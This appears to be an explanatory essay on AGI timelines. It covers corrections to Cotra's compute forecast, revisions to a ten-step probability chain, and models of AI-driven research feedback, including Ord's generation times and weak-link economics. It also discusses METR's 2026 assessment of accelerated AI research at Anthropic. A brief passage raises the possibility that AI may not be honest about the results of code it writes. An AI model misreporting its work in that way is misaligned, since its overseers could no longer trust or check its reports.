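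The error was so damaging because it compounds every year. Developers' "effective computing" is the amount of computing they have, multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured growth was 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance from 2020 to AGI as about twelve factors of ten, which would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the measured one, if the rates stay constant.

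| Assumptions | Growth in effective computing per year | Years to grow a trillionfold (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Corrected for the amount of computing only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Corrected for algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Corrected for both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all of the error. When another analyst put the measured rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, which also allowed for AI improving itself, the estimated date moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date is only what the model implies and doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. But Cotra had originally given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for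 such important rates.

An error in a single step of a chain of probabilities can't distort the total as much, because no probability can exceed 100%. Even if low running costs were certain, the total would be only 2.5%. The ten-step forecast is vulnerable because one mistaken belief can affect several steps. Algorithmic progress influences whether suitable methods exist, how much AGI costs to run, and how many chips and power stations it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also more pessimistic than Cotra about how much computing AGI would need, and her forecast has already turned out to be too slow.

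### Two sets of revisions

How far to revise each step is a matter of judgment. The table shows the result of two sets of revisions, which are illustrations, not new forecasts. The first assumes large technical gains and no change in the risk of derailment. The second assumes small technical gains and that faster progress has raised the risk of derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay and war.

| Step | Estimate in 2023 | Direction of the evidence | First set | Second set |
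|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Up | 80% | 70% |
| Fast learning | 40% | Up, mainly for work that is easy to check | 60% | 40% |
| Running costs | 16% | Up | 50% | 25% |
| Robots | 60% | Neither way | 60% | 60% |
| Chips and power | 46% | Up, if AGI needs less computing | 64% | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Neither way so far | 70% | 55% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | Perhaps down | 90% | 80% |
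| No derailment by war | 70% | Slightly up, unless rivalry over AI grows | 70% | 60% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Slightly up | 90% | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | Slightly up | 95% | 95% |
| Product (own calculation) | 0.40% | | 3.5% | 0.44% |

The first set of estimates makes the event nearly nine times as likely, while the second barely changes its probability. Someone can therefore accept that AI has become much better and cheaper since 2023 and still give about the same answer as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The technical steps matter more here than the risks of derailment, since combining the first set's technical estimates with the second set's derailment risks gives 2.1%, still five times the original figure.

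Neither set reaches 10%, the bottom of the range that the contest judges gave in 2023. A forecaster who otherwise accepted the first set would have to put algorithms, fast learning and running costs at about 90% each to reach it. Both sets keep all ten steps, so a forecaster who agrees with Christiano that some are unnecessary would get a higher probability from the same evidence.

Another way to check the size of a revision is to ask how much more likely the progress since 2023 was in a world that will reach transformative AGI by 2043 than in one that won't. Moving from 0.4% to 10% requires that progress to be about 28 times as likely, and moving to the first set's 3.5% requires a factor of about nine (own calculation). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected impressive AI in either kind of world, so a person revising up from their 0.4% would need to explain why the progress was so much more likely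 in one than in the other. This doesn't apply to people who never believed the 0.4%, since they have no reason to start from it.

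## Whether the milestones will spread out or bunch together

Sanders and Christiano traced most of their disagreement about the ten-step forecast to how much AI would speed up its own development. That speedup would affect the dates of the milestones as well as their probabilities. If AI can do research, reaching early milestones could bring the remaining inventions forward, and gaps of decades could shrink to years or months. People who expect a sudden change also argue that AI might have little effect while one essential part is missing, and a very large effect once somebody supplies it.

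### AI that does AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimated that the computing available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that a given amount of computing could do about ten times as much AI work each year as the year before. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At that rate, AI would go from doing 4% as much research as people to doing 25 times as much in two years (own calculation).

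Adding researchers doesn't increase discoveries proportionally, and some research has to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics. They also thought that human decisions would be hard to speed up. To show why slow decisions matter, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Scientists would test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

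The best evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

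Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

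Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, and that AI contributed little entirely on its own. The rise over six months was very fast, but the 26% figure doesn't show that AI had replaced a quarter of the researchers.

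### Forecasts of a short gap

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. AI counts as an "automated coder" when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" when the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

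Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

After METR published its assessment, the group moved its dates much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They therefore saw a substantial chance that AI would pass both milestones within about 14 months.

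Several of their simpler methods left out any further speedup from automation and still gave dates for the superhuman researcher between late 2027 and mid-2028. Those dates therefore depend little on feedback, but the forecast of a short gap afterwards depends on automated researchers quickly producing better versions of themselves.

The group had revised its dates largely because of one report. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions about what it was. A model that has just failed this badly is a weak basis for confidence in its new dates, even if its forecast was too low.

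Other people who took the report seriously changed their minds less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group had moved in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode hosted by Patel (2026). They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed supply of computing and data ever more efficiently until it achieves about ten years' progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

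### How short the feedback loop can get

A simple equation shows why feedback might run away. Let A be how efficiently an AI uses its computing, and suppose that:

rate at which A increases = k × Aʳ

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A has a vertical asymptote, meaning it grows to infinity by a definite date. For example, if r is 2 and k and the starting value of A are both 1, then A equals 1/(1 − t), which passes every finite number before t reaches 1.

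In models based on the economics of research, r equals 1 + λ − β. Doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and λ (lambda) measures how much the extra researchers help. Lambda is 1 if doubling their number doubles their output, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The software-only singularity requires λ to be greater than β, so that the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

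Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objected that this equation treats improvement as continuous. In reality, AI has to design an improvement and somebody has to build or train the improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If the successive generation times are T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, he proved that A reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

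1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
2. A grows without limit as the loop repeats.

If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. If the generations instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the generation time has any minimum, even one second, A never reaches infinity in a finite time, however much each loop adds.

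Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the work of improving them. Each doubling then makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many occur within four years.

A minimum generation time changes this result. Suppose one milestone requires five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) and a later one ten (roughly 1,000-fold).

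| Shortest possible doubling | Time to the earlier milestone | Gap before the later one (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, so no speed-up | 10 years | 10 years |
| One year | 6 years | 5 years |
| Six months | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Three months | 4 years | 15 months |
| No minimum | 3.9 years | About six weeks |

A minimum doubling time of six months or less hardly affects the date of the earlier milestone. The minimum has a much larger effect on the gap between milestones. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the later milestones will arrive within weeks of one another, but not to expect them decades apart.

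Ord thought the minimum would vary between kinds of improvement. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but this alone would probably stop helping soon if the model stayed the same. Better training methods take months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expected growth to accelerate while AI was shortening the loop, then to continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate until it approached some limit on ability.

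The AI Futures Project had made a similar correction that August. In its earlier model, AI benefited from better software immediately. When the forecasters added the time needed to train a new AI model, very fast progress after automated coding became less likely. One of them, Brendan Halstead, added a 25% chance that some unknown delay would stretch the interval from automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months. He also shortened many of the longest intervals, because the forecasting model left out AI's help with designing and making chips.

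A singularity-like transition doesn't require a vertical asymptote. Ord pointed out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, people would face a decade of progress every year. An institution that needs five years to adapt would then face, in that time, as much change as fifty years brought at the earlier pace.

### The last missing part

The feedback argument is about how quickly AI reaches each milestone. A jump could also happen without acceleration if the milestones have their effects only when combined.

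The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of combination in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his model, making something requires several tasks, and its value depends on the quality of all of them multiplied together:

value = highest possible value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

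Each q is 1 for perfect work and 0 for complete failure. Ten tasks done at 90% quality give 35% of the highest value, which matches the 35% chance of completing a chain of ten steps that are each 90% likely. If nine tasks are perfect and the tenth is done at 10% quality, the product has a tenth of its highest value. Perfecting the tenth task makes the product ten times as valuable.

Developers also have more reason to supply a missing part when the others are ready. Perfecting the tenth task raises the value from 10% to 100% of the maximum if the other nine are perfect, but only from about 0.02% to 0.2% if each of them is at 50%. The same improvement therefore adds about 500 times as much value in the first case (own calculation). Money and talent should move towards the last obstacle as a result, which could shorten the final gap.

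The strongest case for a sudden change combines these arguments. For years, AI gets better at most parts of research but still needs people for a few, so progress speeds up only moderately. Companies then concentrate on those few parts. When AI can do the last one, all of the research runs at machine speed, and AI quickly reaches the remaining milestones. People would have seen plenty of useful AI beforehand, but nothing that prepared them for the final change.

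Economists who study "weak links" describe the same situation but put more emphasis on the slow years. A weak link is a task that limits the whole process because other tasks can't replace it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. In later work, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti concluded that automation would speed up growth only slowly, because the tasks left to people hold back output even when machines do most tasks and keep improving.

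To see how this affects speed, suppose a research project consists of tasks done one after another. AI does some of them 100 times as fast as people do, and the rest still go at a human pace. If AI does a share f of the work, then:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole project (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
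| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Weak links keep the early gains small but don't guarantee a gradual finish. While people still do half the work, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. But if AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 10% of the work makes the project about 11 times as fast as it was with 90% automated. If AI learns the last few tasks several years apart, people will see the project's speed rise from 9 to 50 to 100 times the original. If it learns them all at once, the speed will jump straight from 9 to 100 times.

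There is some evidence of weak links in software. A study described in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents let people write more code but not finish more software, because human reviewers become the bottleneck. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although the company's progress only doubled. METR considered the staff's informal estimates very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If AI did 45% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and had no effect on the rest, progress would be 1.7 times as fast (own calculation).

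Progress in AI also requires computing power for experiments, and better researchers can't create more of it at will. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues considered a 1.7-fold increase in overall progress much more impressive than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

Trust may be another bottleneck. Halstead thought AI's reliability and its alignment with its developers' aims might hold back automated coding. If AI can write code much faster than anyone can check whether it is honest about the result, further technical skill will add little. A general method for making AI trustworthy would solve this problem for many tasks at once and could lead to a jump, whereas better checking might have to come one task at a time.

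AI research probably has fewer weak links than the rest of the economy, since much of it happens on computers. The milestones that depend mainly on software could therefore arrive close together while those that need chips, power or robots come much later.

### How dependence affects the gaps

Dependence between milestones can raise the probability that they all happen. If a forecaster keeps the same range of dates for each milestone, dependence usually also brings the milestones closer together in time.

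Suppose human-level AI and capable robots are each equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050.

| How the two dates are related | Chance of both by 2030 | Average date of the later one | Average gap (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 2045 | 10 years |
| Same year in 90% of cases | 45% | 2041 | 2 years |
| Always the same year | 50% | 2040 | None |

The gap is the later date minus the earlier one, and the two dates together always add up to the same total as the date for AI plus the date for robots. Therefore:

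average gap = 2 × average later date − (average date for AI + average date for robots)

If each milestone's average date stays fixed, moving the second arrival one year earlier on average must move the first one year later, so the gap between them shrinks by two years. In the table, the average date of the first arrival moves from 2035 to 2040 as dependence increases.

Anyone who raises the probability of the transition only by assuming more dependence therefore has to accept less warning. This is a problem for people who think that multiplying separate estimates makes the transition look too unlikely but who also expect society to get decades of warning. In the earlier example with five independent developments, the first arrives in year 4 on average and the last in year 46. Suppose a common cause made all five arrive on the same day, without changing the chance that each one arrives by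 any given date. That day would come in year 20 on average. The chance that all five arrive within 20 years would rise from 10% to 63%, but there would be no gaps between them (own calculation).

A shared delay works differently because it can move both dates without changing the gap between them. Suppose AI is due in 2030 and robots in 2040, and there is a 50% chance that a war delays both by ten years. They arrive either in 2030 and 2040 or in 2040 and 2050, so the dates are perfectly correlated but the gap is always ten years. If AI and robots instead each had an independent 50% chance of a ten-year delay from separate wars, the gap would be 0, 10 or 20 years. It would still average ten, because robots never arrive before AI and the average gap is therefore the difference between their average dates. The chance of having both by 2040 would be 50% in either case (own calculation).

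Feedback changes the dates themselves. If AI shortened the remaining work on robots from ten years to two, the robots would arrive in 2032 without a war and in 2042 with one. The chance of having both AI and the robots by 2035 would rise from zero to 50%, and the gap between them would fall to two years (own calculation). A forecaster who says two milestones "share a cause" therefore has to explain whether that cause brings their dates together, delays both equally or makes one speed up the other.

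### What the spacing has looked like so far

AI's abilities have arrived unevenly. Claude was already leading some of Anthropic's research when Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Far more people can fold laundry than can do AI research, so an AI that overtakes people at one task may still be far behind them at another that seems easier.

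AI's research skills may develop more evenly than some people expected. Forecasters often expect AI to acquire "research taste", the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing, well after it can write code. Halstead mentioned preliminary results that put the Claude model Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, on tasks whose results are easy to check. If this also holds where results are hard to check, automated coding and automated research could arrive close together. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

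Use of AI has lagged behind its abilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted when they called AI a normal technology. Public attention may have lagged too. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. Its largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though the forecasters thought it might be a poor measure.

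Outsiders also don't see every milestone when a company reaches it. METR's assessment covered three new models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. If a company passes several milestones internally and then releases one powerful model, everyone else experiences a jump. Teachers, courts and regulators don't get the time that the company's staff had to adjust to each improvement.

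The record so far gives some support to both sides. The gaps between AI's progress on different tasks, and between having a system and using it, have been long enough for people to adapt to some uses of AI before others. The acceleration at Anthropic is the most direct sign that later gaps could be shorter, but doubling the speed only halves them.

### What would favour each side

Ord suggested that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times fell from months to weeks and each new model still brought as large an improvement as before, a rapid series of milestones would become much more likely. If they stopped falling at several months, the gaps between milestones would probably be a year or more. Companies would have to report both the time and the size of the improvement, since a company can release models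 more often by changing less in each one.

The share of research that AI leads is another useful measure when compared with the overall pace of progress. If Claude's share rose from 26% to 90% but Anthropic's progress remained only two or three times as fast as before, the other 10%, or the supply of computing, would be a serious bottleneck. A ninefold acceleration would suggest that there were few such bottlenecks.

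Rising growth rates would be weaker evidence of growth towards a vertical asymptote than many people would assume. Ord showed that a measure of AI's ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on for ever without reaching one. He also warned that a forecaster can't tell from a limited stretch of data whether growth will eventually run away, because that depends on what happens later. METR's time horizon is a particularly poor guide to this, since it would become infinite if AI did one set of tasks with perfect reliability, even if AI remained worse than people at other tasks.

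The forecasts for 2027 will be a clearer test. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives that year and top-expert-dominating AI follows within about 12 months, Kokotajlo's view of the gap will look right. If the researcher arrives but AI still can't do most other expert work three years later, the likely reasons will be weak links or slow feedback loops. If no such researcher has arrived by the end of 2028, the forecasters were wrong about the date, but that alone won't show how long the gap between the two milestones will be.

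A deliberate slowdown would make all these observations harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down, but Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call. If companies do slow down, the milestones could arrive far apart even though feedback would otherwise have brought them close together.
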